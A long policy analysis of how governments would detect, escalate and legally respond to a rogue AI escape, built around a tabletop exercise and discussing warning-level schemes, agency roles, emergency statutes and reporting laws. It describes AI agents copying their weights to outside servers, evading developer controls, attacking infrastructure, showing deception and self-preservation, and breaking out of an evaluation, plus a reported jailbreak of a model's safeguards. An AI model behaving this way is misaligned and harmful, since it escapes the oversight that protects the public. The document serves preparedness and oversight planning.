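Even so, a channel for communicating with the agents could be useful. The agents might accept a bargain if they wanted something the government could supply, and officials could check some of their statements against events. Until then, the committee would do better to plan around what it can observe, such as which systems the agents control and how fast they are spreading.

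### When an incident becomes a crisis

The European officials, who were rehearsing a crisis of criminal misuse, disagreed about whether the pace and scale of the attacks amounted to a national crisis or a more routine operational problem. Without clear triggers agreed in advance, they spent time on this debate rather than on responding. National agencies also had no baseline assessment of how exposed their infrastructure was, so they could not decide what to protect first. Attribution is not among the six issues that Shamir and colleagues say dominated the discussion.

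Robot Insurgency largely avoids this argument because it begins with deaths and a cabinet-level meeting already in session. The European result suggests that knowing the culprit would not have been enough to make a government act.

Writing good triggers is difficult. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) examines the criteria in current AI rules. California's SB 53, a law on frontier models, sets thresholds of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The 26 deaths in Los Angeles would not reach the casualty threshold on their own. The law governs what companies must report, not when a government declares an emergency, but a cabinet that adopted a similar threshold would have the same problem.

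Gomez and colleagues point to financial regulation as a better model. The European Union's rules on digital resilience in finance combine several smaller measures, including disruption to more than 10 per cent of users, a duration of over 24 hours and effects in two or more member states. Banks also compare their fraud losses with a normal level and escalate when the losses exceed an agreed tolerance. Gomez and colleagues recommend this approach for slow, continuous harms, such as psychological harm to chatbot users, but it would also suit the European officials' question, because cyberattacks happen every day and a sudden change in their rate is more informative than the fact that they occur. However, setting a tolerance requires a baseline, which was one of the things the officials lacked.

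### Warning signs and severity levels

Researchers have proposed ways to predict a loss of control and to grade it once it happens. Somani and colleagues list deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication as warning signs that researchers have already found in advanced models, but report no consensus on which signs are the best predictors. Detection relies mainly on developers' own tests before release and their monitoring afterwards, but models may behave differently in tests than in use.

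Tkeshelashvili and colleagues offer the most detailed scheme. They borrow it from Cold War military intelligence, where analysts listed what an enemy would probably do before an attack and then watched for it. An "indicator" is a behaviour that could signal progress towards loss of control, and an "indication" is evidence that the behaviour has occurred. They name seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of a wrongly learned goal, and gradual drift in a model's behaviour. The indications then determine a warning level.

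| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications anywhere |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies pointing to the same indicator |
| 3, high | Repeated incidents with a consistent pattern, or two or more indicators in one system |
| 4, severe | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
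| 5, emergency | Controls have failed, corrective measures do not work and harm is occurring at scale |

Gruetzemacher grades incidents by the response they justify. A Class 0 incident justifies, at most, isolating a single facility. Class 1 justifies restrictions on data centres, networks or robots, and Class 2 an emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure, including power. As a rule of thumb, a government should adopt a class of measures only when the incident threatens roughly as much damage as the measures would cause. Class 2 measures could harm billions of people, so Gruetzemacher wants extremely high confidence that the threat is real, but acknowledges that it may be impossible to reach that confidence quickly.

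None of these schemes would have settled the argument in turn 1. If Chinese officers directed the attack, it was not a loss of control and falls outside the Institute for Security and Technology's scale. If the agents acted alone, it belongs at or near the top. Players would have had to identify the culprit before they could assign a level. Gruetzemacher's classes have the same limitation, since an infrastructure attack by a rogue AI calls for different measures than one by a foreign state.

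The warning levels could still have helped beforehand. A committee that had spent the previous month reading reports of AI agents evading their operators at several companies would have given more weight to the possibility of a rogue AI. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues intend the levels for this kind of monitoring, but they concede that the systems may already be in wide use by Level 4, and that at the highest levels AI may move too fast for people to contain it.

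Analysts would also need to agree on the level, which may be harder than the table suggests. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues link the coding assistant's behaviour to deception, self-preservation and scheming. Three indicators in a single case is one of the marks of Level 4, yet they call the event isolated and quickly contained, which sounds like Level 2. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, analysts applied the scale to a set of real incidents and chose Level 2, while noting a "concerning convergence" of five indicators. That rating is defensible if the indicators came from separate incidents, but it looks low if they appeared together. The analysts also raised questions that someone would have to answer before a clearer assessment was possible.

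Gomez and colleagues devised eight checks, applied in order, to sort incidents into those that need international coordination, those that merit an alert and those that need no international response. For each of ten cases, they asked which check would have triggered a response and what evidence available at the time would have supported it. The checks worked reliably for sudden, severe events in which investigators could identify the AI's role. Turn 1 of Robot Insurgency is sudden and severe, but the first check is whether AI played a role, and nobody knows that yet. The check allows for degrees of confidence, so a strong suspicion might be enough, but the committee would then have argued about how strong its suspicion was.

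A developer would be in a much better position. The third check calls for immediate escalation if a model's weights have left the company's servers without permission or the developer has lost control of it, even if no one has been harmed. Staff who discovered this would already know that AI was involved. If they had told the government a few days before the attack, the committee would have started with a strong lead. But as Gomez and colleagues read SB 53, the escape of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death, injury or property damage. In RAND's scenario, that condition might not have been met until people were already dying in Los Angeles. The only trigger Gomez and colleagues find in the law that applies before anyone has confirmed harm is a model deceiving its developer to subvert the controls on it.

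## Deciding who leads the response

A developer's employee who discovers that a model has copied itself to outside servers has to decide whom in the government to call. For *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) wrote three fictional emergencies, including a loss of control at a company that uses AI to speed up its own research, and considered what US federal officials could detect and do at each step. They thought a warning could easily stall between the first official who hears it and the people senior enough to act. A junior official may not know where to send it. A senior official may not see why an AI that is good at AI research threatens national security, or may be alarmed but not know whom to contact. Wasil and colleagues reasoned through the scenarios themselves and did not test their conclusions on officials.

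### What the exercises recorded about command

The players in Robot Insurgency did not have to decide who would lead, because they started as the Principals Committee. Smith and colleagues report no dispute over which agency should lead, and they did not try to measure confusion about it. We can learn little from this about a real incident, because the players could agree that somebody should isolate the data centres without any of them having to send a team.

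The players noticed that they lacked a plan for finding compromised systems, tracking them and shutting them down, which a lead agency would normally own. They said that the United States had not done the thinking needed to write one. They fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors, which partly settles who leads because a designated federal agency looks after each sector. But the fictional attack hit driverless cars, water and power on the same day, which would have brought in several of those agencies at once.

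The exercise at the Institute for Security and Technology came closer to testing who would lead because its players represented separate agencies. The organisers write that players had to work around "institutional blind spots", but give no example. Peter Huang's remark that there was no plan or manual came from this session. Shamir and colleagues report that the European officials also wanted new institutions to coordinate the government's response. So players in all three sets of exercises felt they lacked a plan or a means of coordination. None of the accounts describes officials arguing over who was in charge.

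Reporting on the US government provides better evidence of confusion. In *‘It feels like early COVID’*, a CNN report from August 2026, Gold found little consensus in the White House about who was ultimately responsible for overseeing AI. The Office of the National Cyber Director, the Pentagon, and the Commerce and Treasury departments all had a role. This was about routine oversight, and officials who disagree over that may still cooperate in an emergency, but they would begin it without having settled who was in charge.

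### The existing plan for a cyberattack

The United States has a division of labour for major cyber incidents, which President Obama established in 2016 through Presidential Policy Directive 41. According to CISA (2023), the National Cyber Incident Response Plan sets out how federal agencies, companies, and state and local governments should organise under the directive. The work falls into four "lines of effort". The table illustrates them with an attack in which criminals have encrypted a hospital chain's files.

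| Line of effort | Who leads | What they do for the hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Threat response | The FBI | Collects evidence, identifies the criminals, and disrupts or arrests them |
| Asset response | CISA | Helps the hospitals close the security hole and restore their systems, and warns other possible victims |
| Intelligence support | The intelligence community, through the Office of the Director of National Intelligence | Analyses who the attackers are and what they may do next |
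| Affected entity response | The hospital chain | Keeps treating patients and deals with staff, patients and regulators |

All four run at the same time, and no one is in charge of them all. If an incident is likely to do demonstrable harm to national security, the economy or public safety, the lead agencies form a temporary coordination group, which can include the affected companies. A separate group run by the National Security Council handles policy. Each agency keeps its own legal powers, so the groups work by agreement unless someone at the White House settles a disagreement.

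The current National Cyber Incident Response Plan dates from 2016, before AI agents could do much by themselves. CISA's *NCIRP 2024 Fact Sheet* (2023) scheduled a new version for approval by the end of 2024. That December the agency released a draft for public comment, and CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update* (2024) carries a warning that it does not represent the government's final position. CISA lists the comment period as closed, and no final version appears to have followed, so a committee meeting in a crisis would presumably rely on the 2016 plan.

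One part of the gap has narrowed since Huang spoke. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) reports that in October 2026 three federal bodies issued ten voluntary practices for handling rogue AI agents, covering preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. The three were CISA, the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects electronic intelligence, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards body. Organisations whose agents escape now have guidance to follow, but because the practices are voluntary, they cannot oblige any agency to take charge.

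### Where a rogue AI falls between the roles

The FBI would have plenty to do in turn 2 of Robot Insurgency, because it knows how to trace the owners of the servers running the agents. Its investigations usually aim at an arrest or an indictment, but here there may be nobody to charge. They could also interfere with repairs, because investigators may want to leave an infected server running to watch the agents, while CISA's engineers want to wipe it before the infection spreads. RAND's players also wanted to capture a copy of the model for study. Under the 2016 plan, the agencies would have to reach a compromise among themselves, perhaps several times an hour.

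The developer's position is awkward too. CISA treats a company that asks for help as a victim, and a developer may well be one if the agents broke through its defences and damaged its systems. But the attack also started on those systems, and the developer's lawyers will know that people whose water supply has failed will want to find out whether the company was careless. CISA relies heavily on companies volunteering what went wrong. A developer might volunteer much less if the FBI were in the same coordination group and could use what it said in an investigation.

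Intelligence analysts would be valuable in turn 1, when the committee needed to know whether Beijing was involved. They have less experience with the question players asked in turn 2, about the AI system's motives. AI companies probably employ more people who could help answer it. Some of the copies would also be running on American servers, where the law limits what foreign intelligence agencies may collect.

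In turn 2 of every run, players wanted to attack the source of the incident, which none of the four lines of effort provides for. Their options ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics with a burst of energy. The company that owns a data centre could isolate it with CISA's advice, but only the armed forces could use a pulse weapon. As the options become harsher, the natural lead passes from a civilian agency to the Pentagon, and the government would have to decide when to transfer it. Legal authority for any of these steps is a further problem.

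### The Commerce Department's testing body

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, was created after the government wrote the 2016 plan. It tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with their developers, so it might be the only civilian office that had examined the model before it escaped. Gold reports that much of the industry regards CAISI as the government's natural point of contact.

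CAISI is also small, with about 30 staff, less than $15 million a year and no permanent director at the time of Gold's report. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, has three times the staff. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to give it early access to their models, as OpenAI and Anthropic already had. A few days later the announcement was removed from its website at the White House's request. Gold's sources, who are mostly anonymous, said that officials also told CAISI to stop communicating with the public and to stay out of interagency meetings. If such an instruction were in force on the day of an escape, the people who had tested the model would be absent from the meetings about how to respond.

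Some in the administration would rather give the testing to the NSA, which already works with CAISI. Others have replied that only CAISI has the right staff and that the NSA's rules on sensitive information would complicate matters. Both sides' points about testing models before release also apply in an emergency. The NSA could probably do more than CAISI to follow the agents through foreign networks, but it would find it harder to tell a cloud company quickly what it had seen and how.

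Under the White House's AI Action Plan, CAISI's task is to help write the procedures for a national response, and nobody in this dispute was proposing that it should run one. *AI Incident Management*, a NIST presentation (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), quotes the relevant passage, which puts NIST, including CAISI, in charge of working with industry to bring AI into incident-response standards and frameworks. That work could be very useful to whoever leads the response.

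### Rules of engagement for a machine

Rules of engagement tell armed forces when, and against what, they may use force. Robot Insurgency's players wanted such rules for autonomous systems, partly so that the government could respond quickly. Smith and colleagues list this as a playbook for somebody to develop but do not suggest what it should contain.

Existing American rules allow commanders to act in self-defence against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. Agents that have seized a factory have arguably committed a hostile act, but it is much harder to judge the intent of an agent that has copied itself to a university's server and done nothing since. Instead of judging intent, officials could treat any unauthorised copy as a target. That rule would be simple to apply, but it would also cover copies that posed little danger.

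Another difficulty is that an agent usually runs on machines that belong to somebody else, so a weapon that destroys the machines harms their owner. If the owner is a hospital, the weapon may harm patients too. Written rules would have to say how much damage to bystanders is acceptable at each level of threat, and how to respond if an agent offers to stop. Such an offer would be harder to verify than a soldier's surrender, because the agent might have other copies.

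The rules must also name who gives the order. Gruetzemacher argues that preparing the escalating measures for an adversarial loss of control requires authorisation at the level of national security officials, while operators could install the automatic cut-offs for accidental cases now, with much less political agreement. On this view, an engineer or software could trip a cut-off that is easy to reset, while the President would decide whether to cut power to a region. This division is weakest in the first hour, when nobody may know whether the loss of control is accidental or adversarial.

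### A standing lead or White House coordination

Some proposals would name one agency in advance. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes a report that proposes making AI a critical infrastructure sector with CISA as its lead agency. The industry would gain access to a range of federal services, and developers would know whom to call. CISA has some practice in the role. In June 2024, it ran the federal government's first exercise on responding to AI security incidents, working with private companies through a standing partnership.

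Wasil and colleagues would instead create an AI emergency preparedness office, modelled on the pandemic office the government set up after Covid-19. Its staff would talk regularly to developers, forecast dangerous capabilities and alert the President in an emergency. Emergency plans would contain flowcharts of what to do and contact details for people at AI companies, compute providers and security agencies. Agencies would sign agreements about their duties beforehand and hold drills to test the arrangements.

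Players in only one run of Robot Insurgency realised that the agents had probably compromised the telephone and data networks. That possibility is another reason to settle roles early, because White House coordination depends on people being able to reach each other, while agencies that already know their jobs can start work without a conference call.

One argument against a standing lead is rank. CISA cannot give orders to the FBI or the armed forces, and it should not decide whether to ask Beijing for help or send ships towards Taiwan, the choice that divided players in turn 1. Another is timing, because an agency that leads on AI incidents would have to take charge before anyone had shown that AI was responsible. If the attacker turned out to be the Chinese military, the government would have started with the wrong agency in charge.

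White House coordination avoids both problems, since the President can overrule any department and the National Security Council handles war, diplomacy and domestic security together. Administration officials told Gold that spreading AI work over several departments suited a technology that affects so many industries. In October 2026 President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", named after his preferred term for AI, to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure operators and civil society groups. Geller (2026) noted in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA was absent from it.

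A month later, experts told Geller that without CISA the task force could stumble when working with critical infrastructure operators. A White House group can coordinate cabinet departments, but it is unlikely to know the engineers at a particular water company. It also depends heavily on who holds office. *Trump's cyber leadership shake-up comes at a critical moment* (Sabin, 2026) described a "leadership vacuum" in the administration's top cybersecurity posts that November. Shortly before the task force's launch, *The president has called for AI leadership. Here's the mission* (Cilluffo and Sellers, 2026) had called for clear accountability in federal AI leadership, which a coordinating body does not automatically provide.

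The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, proposed an interagency working group on AI and national security that reports regularly to Congress, contingency plans that let officials act faster, and closer links among the agencies that would respond. It also proposed that AI companies help update the playbooks of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

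A combination seems more sensible than either extreme. One agency could lead the response on the first day, with the authority to take the developer's call, summon the FBI and CAISI, and start the no-regret actions. The Principals Committee would take over once the response involved military force, foreign governments or the shutdown of essential services. Those conditions are easier to recognise quickly than a threshold of deaths or damages, and officials could apply them without knowing who the attacker is. The arrangement would still fail if the first agency kept control too long, or if its staff did not recognise the call as an emergency.

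RAND could test this by adding an earlier turn to Robot Insurgency. The turn could begin with the developer's phone call and put the FBI, CISA, CAISI and the Pentagon in separate rooms, so the organisers could see how long it took before somebody was in charge.

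## Legal powers over a developer and its computers

Players in every run of Robot Insurgency wanted to switch off machines that belonged to other people, but the after-action report names no statute that would have allowed it. Smith and colleagues write that participants were unsure of the right mechanism for a targeted shutdown. Players in two runs raised concerns about security and civil rights while backcasting, when they considered building shutdown switches into many kinds of networked products before any crisis. The report does not mention anyone asking, during the emergency, whether the President could lawfully order a private data centre to close.

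A real committee could ask government lawyers what legal powers it had, and a two-hour game can reasonably skip the question. Other rehearsals cover it in little more detail. In *Intelligence Rising*, a team could try to nationalise a company, and a facilitator decided whether it succeeded. In their fictional loss-of-control scenario, Wasil and colleagues wrote that the government should halt development of the system and secure its weights within 48 hours of detecting the warning signs, but they named no legal power for doing either.

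A President cannot take over a business just by declaring that national security requires it. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman had no authority to seize the country's steel mills to head off a strike, because Congress had not given him that power. If the owner of a data centre does not agree to switch it off, officials need authority from a statute or a judge, except where the danger to life is so immediate that police may act without a warrant. That exception might cover one server room that controls a water plant, but it is very unlikely to cover a nationwide shutdown.

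### Emergency powers written for other emergencies

The Defense Production Act of 1950 is the broadest law the government might use. It lets the President require companies to put government orders ahead of all others, and to allocate "materials, services, and facilities" for the national defence, which the Act defines to include protecting critical infrastructure. Presidents have delegated the power over most industrial goods and services to the Commerce Department. Under its rules, Commerce can give a company only hours to accept or refuse an order in an emergency, and it can also direct a company to stop using a facility for a particular purpose.

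Congress designed the Defense Production Act to make companies produce things, and the government has rarely used the Act's allocation power since the Cold War. A company could argue in court that switching off a data centre is not allocation. Wilfully disobeying an order carries at most a $10,000 fine and a year in prison, and most of the Act's powers lapse unless Congress renews them. The Act's most useful provision may be its protection from damages claims for companies that comply. A developer that wanted to shut down might ask for an order so that its customers could not sue.

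Most American sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA). Once the President declares an emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat at least substantially from abroad, the government may block property and transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest. The Treasury can impose such a block within a day. A national emergency over malicious cyber activity from abroad has been in force since 2015. If the agents rented servers through a foreign front company, officials could freeze its accounts.

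IEEPA is much less suited to an American model that escapes from an American company, because the threat originates in the United States. Sanctions also target people and organisations, and an AI agent is legally neither. The Supreme Court held in February 2026 that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs, which suggests that judges will not stretch its wording far to suit a President.

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 comes closest to an internet shutdown power. In any national emergency, the President may close radio stations and certain other transmitting devices. For wire communication, which would include the cables that carry internet traffic, the President must first proclaim a state or threat of war involving the United States. The President can then immediately close facilities or put them under government control, with compensation for the owners. Lawyers would have to argue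 over whether a data centre is a facility for wire communication or only a building connected to one, and they would have to identify who was threatening the country with war.

Search warrants are a more ordinary tool. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to break into or damage computers without authorisation. Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure lets a judge authorise agents, by telephone in urgent cases, to seize property used in a crime. Since 2016 a single judge has been able to authorise remote access to damaged computers in five or more judicial districts. In April 2021 the FBI used a warrant to delete hackers' back doors from hundreds of private email servers, and told the owners afterwards.

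A warrant depends on a crime, though, and a crime normally needs a person or organisation with some guilty intent. No court appears to have decided whether an AI agent acting on its own can commit a crime. Prosecutors could accuse whoever built or released the agents, but a developer that never meant them to leave its servers may have broken no criminal law.

In Robot Insurgency, the government would therefore have had more legal power while it suspected China than after it learned that the agents had acted alone. In turn 1, a possible Chinese attack would support a proclamation of a threat of war, meet IEEPA's requirement of a foreign source and give the FBI human suspects. The discovery in turn 2 would weaken all of these arguments, just as the players wanted harsher measures. Officials could prepare by working out beforehand which orders would stay valid if the suspect changed.

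### Export controls and the order of June 2026

The government has already used an existing power to take frontier models offline. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own staff. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours. Access returned on 1 July, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026).

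The dispute was about what users could get out of the models, which had stayed on the servers where Anthropic ran them. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could help someone make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and had exposed a few minor flaws that the government already knew about and that other public models could also reveal.

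The probable legal basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the regulations that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security makes under it. A new control normally goes through public rule-making, but the bureau can avoid that delay by sending a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately. Nvidia received such letters in 2025 about selling certain products to China, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). The June letter was also an "is informed" letter, according to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*.

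Rozenshtein sets out what the order might lawfully cover. Weights fit the regulations best, because they are technology that a company could send abroad. But customers who use a hosted model never receive the weights, so controlling the weights would mainly affect foreign employees. The regulations might also cover dangerous outputs, such as information needed to develop cyberattack tools. It is far from clear that using a model over the internet counts as an export, and in January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend the controls to foreign remote access. Anthropic's quick compliance is therefore better evidence of how a company behaves under pressure than of what a judge would uphold.

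In an escape, a similar letter could do some harm, because researchers who are neither citizens nor permanent residents would lose access to the model, and they might be the people who understood it best. The letter would also come too late if the model had already copied its weights to a server abroad, the clearest kind of export, since a licence requirement could not bring them back. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) makes the same point about published weights, arguing that controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

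The episode also changed how developers deal with the government. An executive order of 2 June had set up a "voluntary framework" for reviewing frontier models and disclaimed any licensing requirement. According to an analysis in Just Security, the order invokes no statute, and a mandatory permit system would need a basis in existing or new law. Two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July.

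In October, Conner (2026) called the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an analysis for the legal publication Lawfare. The administration had not published the framework, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered, who had access to it, or whether developers could still share models with other governments. Conner had argued earlier, in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), that the President had assumed this control without explicit authority from Congress. In an emergency, officials would probably start the same way, by asking the developer to stop, and a developer that had watched Anthropic lose two products in an evening would have good reason to agree.

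### Three places a copy might be running

The table applies these powers to three cases a committee might face on the same day. The entries are inferences from the statutes' wording, since no court has applied these laws to a runaway model.

| Power | Developer's own data centre, developer willing | American cloud company that refuses | Copies on strangers' machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Helpful, because an order limits the developer's liability | Arguable, with a weak penalty | Slow, because every owner needs an order |
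| IEEPA | Little use without a foreign link | Useful if the account holder is foreign | Little use for domestic owners |
| Section 706 | Unnecessary | Needs a threat of war, and may not cover servers | Could close whole networks, with everyone on them |
| Export controls | Fast, but may exclude foreign staff | Can restrict foreign access, but not computing for Americans | Little use |
| Warrant | Unnecessary if the developer consents | Strongest option | Strongest option |

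The government needs almost no legal power over a willing developer that owns its data centre, because the developer's staff can stop the model and the company can invite the FBI in. Officials would still want a binding order, partly to protect the developer and partly because its board might change its mind on the second day, when the lost revenue became clear.

The cloud company is a harder case. Suppose the AI agents rented its servers with a stolen credit card, and the company refuses to disconnect the servers because other customers share them. A warrant would probably be the quickest remedy, since the stolen card suggests an ordinary crime and cloud companies deal with warrants regularly. Investigators could copy the servers' contents as evidence and seize the machines. Getting the company's engineers to do technical work for the government might be harder. In 2016 a judge ordered Apple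 to help the FBI unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple fought the order, and the FBI found another way in before the courts had settled how far such an order could go.

A Defense Production Act directive could apply more broadly than a warrant because it does not require a crime. The cloud company might still decide that a $10,000 fine was cheaper than breaking its contracts. The 26 deaths in Los Angeles make that less likely, but the committee would be relying more on the company's conscience and concern for its reputation than on the penalty.

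The FBI's 2021 operation is the best model for removing copies from other people's computers. One warrant might cover infected computers in many districts, and agents would not have to reach each owner first. In 2021, however, the agents removed small, well-understood pieces of code. Deleting an AI agent from a hospital's computers could stop something the hospital needs, and a judge would want to know how the FBI planned to avoid that. The deletion might also fail for technical reasons.

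A researcher or an admirer of the AI who has a copy of its weights might refuse to delete them, or might publish them for others to download. The government would then also face a constitutional argument. Vagle (2026) writes in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that it is unclear whether model weights count as speech under the First Amendment. Thorlin (2026) concludes in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that a series of rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path for regulating open-weight models.

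### Duties to report an escape

The government can use these powers only if someone in it knows about the escape. California's SB 53 requires a developer to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, and to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

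In Robot Insurgency, a developer that noticed the escape on the day of the attack and took the full 15 days to report it would do so after the agents had begun taking over factories. The 24-hour rule should prevent this, but only if the developer recognises that its model caused the deaths or could soon cause some. A developer that found a copy of its model on an outside server, where it had done no harm, might have nothing to report, because Gomez and colleagues read SB 53 as requiring actual harm.

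The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI fits an escape better because it explicitly covers a model that copies its own weights out of the company. It gives the developer five days to send an initial report, or two if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. Signing the code is voluntary, but the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay.

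Several bills in Congress would create federal duties. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would require all frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to a new official in the Commerce Department. These incidents include loss of control and the removal of weights, even if nobody is harmed, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The bill would also stop states from imposing their own reporting duties of this kind, and the summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. The AI Kill Switch Act keeps the 15-day deadline. Representative Moran introduced a third bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, in late June, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026).

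Pressure for such laws grew after the summer's incidents. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, said that voluntary reports from AI companies had proven insufficient, and called for mandatory reporting with a power to investigate. Somani and colleagues had already suggested in 2025 that governments consider mandatory reporting. Officials would need a way to check reports as well as a deadline for receiving them, because a developer may sincerely believe that it has found every copy of a system when it has not.

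### Whether the government should need a court

One dispute in 2026 was over who should decide that a model is too dangerous to run. On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risks covered include a model evading its developer's controls. A federal judge in Washington would decide, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).

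The two U.S. House bills would let a cabinet secretary act first. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give the power to the Secretary of Commerce, and the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give it to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of CISA.

| | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A federal judge | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security, through CISA |
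| Trigger | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Present or impending risk on the same scale | An incident that has already occurred, such as 10 deaths, $100 million in damage, or loss of control without harm |
| When the developer can go to court | Before any order | After a final order, up to 45 days after the first one | Within 60 days, while the order stays in force |
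| Largest civil fine for disobeying | Unreported | $10 million per violation per day | $20 million per day |

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could first issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement, without prior notice if the danger were too close to allow it. This order would last at most 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only on a fresh finding. The developer could ask for a hearing inside the department, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. Courts could not review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, except for claims that the Act itself was unconstitutional.

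Safety advocates objected strongly to Anthropic's draft bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder than it already was to keep a dangerous model off the market. Anthropic said it would revise the draft, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

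The June order is the best argument for involving a judge. Just Security noted that it was unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic's models, and Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court at the time. The Center for American Progress accepts that a President may need to restrict a model temporarily, but wants disclosure, judicial review and possibly a congressional override. Under the FRONTIER Act, a nineteen-day order like June's could end before any court had considered the evidence for it.

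Judges grant emergency orders in hours, often after hearing only the government, so the main argument for bypassing them, speed, is weaker than it looks. Evidence would be the bigger obstacle, because in the first hours of turn 1 the committee could not have shown a judge that any particular model was responsible. A secretary could act on a strong suspicion, which seems right when people are dying but wrong if it is still only a suspicion six weeks later. A sensible compromise would let the secretary act at once and require a judge's approval within a few days.

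But either bill would leave much of an escape uncovered. Both regulate what a developer does with its model, which no longer includes copies on a stranger's computer. A FRONTIER Act order would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acts in concert with them. That would probably cover a cloud company the developer had hired, but not one that the agents had tricked. The AI Kill Switch Act applies to companies that offer the technology to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it, so a model still under development might fall outside it. It also excludes incidents during structured testing, an exemption a developer might claim if its agents broke out of an evaluation, as OpenAI's did in July.

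The FRONTIER Act would also give federal officials, including the President, their only means of restricting a developer's model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Another letter like June's would be unenforceable if it rested on that ground. The clause would prevent abuse but also remove improvised options, and Congress would have to reconcile it with the separate shutdown power in the AI Kill Switch Act. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists the FRONTIER bill as pending in committee, so for now a government facing an escape would have to rely on the older statutes.

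### Europe and the United Kingdom

Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act explicitly lets the European Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine providers that refuse, by up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. No American statute grants such a power as clearly. But the European power applies to models on the European market, and an unreleased model that escaped from a laboratory in California might never have been on it. Withdrawing a model from the market would also not affect escaped copies.

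British ministers have a broader option in Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. If an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, including through disruption of water, energy or communications, the government can make emergency regulations that allow it to requisition, confiscate or destroy property. The regulations must be necessary, urgent and proportionate, and they lapse unless Parliament approves them within seven days of receiving them. The power does not depend on who caused the emergency, so ministers could use it whether they suspected a foreign state, criminals or a rogue AI, and would not have to start again if the suspect changed. No government used Part 2 in the Act's first twenty years, even during the Covid-19 pandemic.

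## Getting information and help from the developer

A British minister with emergency powers could order the destruction of a server, and an FBI agent could apply for a warrant, but both would first have to identify the server. In the first hours of an escape, the developer's engineers would probably have the best information, because they trained the model, watched it work and still have a copy of it.

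### What officials would need to know

The exercises did not produce a list of questions for the developer, so most of the entries below are inferences.

| Question | What the developer might have | How it would help |
|---|---|---|
| Which model is it, and which version? | Training records, the agent's instructions, and the tools and passwords staff gave it | Engineers could run the same version and watch what it does |
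| Where are the weights? | Logs of who opened the files and how much data left the company, and a list of the hardware the model needs | Investigators could concentrate on data centres with enough suitable chips |
| What can it do? | Results of safety and capability tests | The committee could decide what to protect first |
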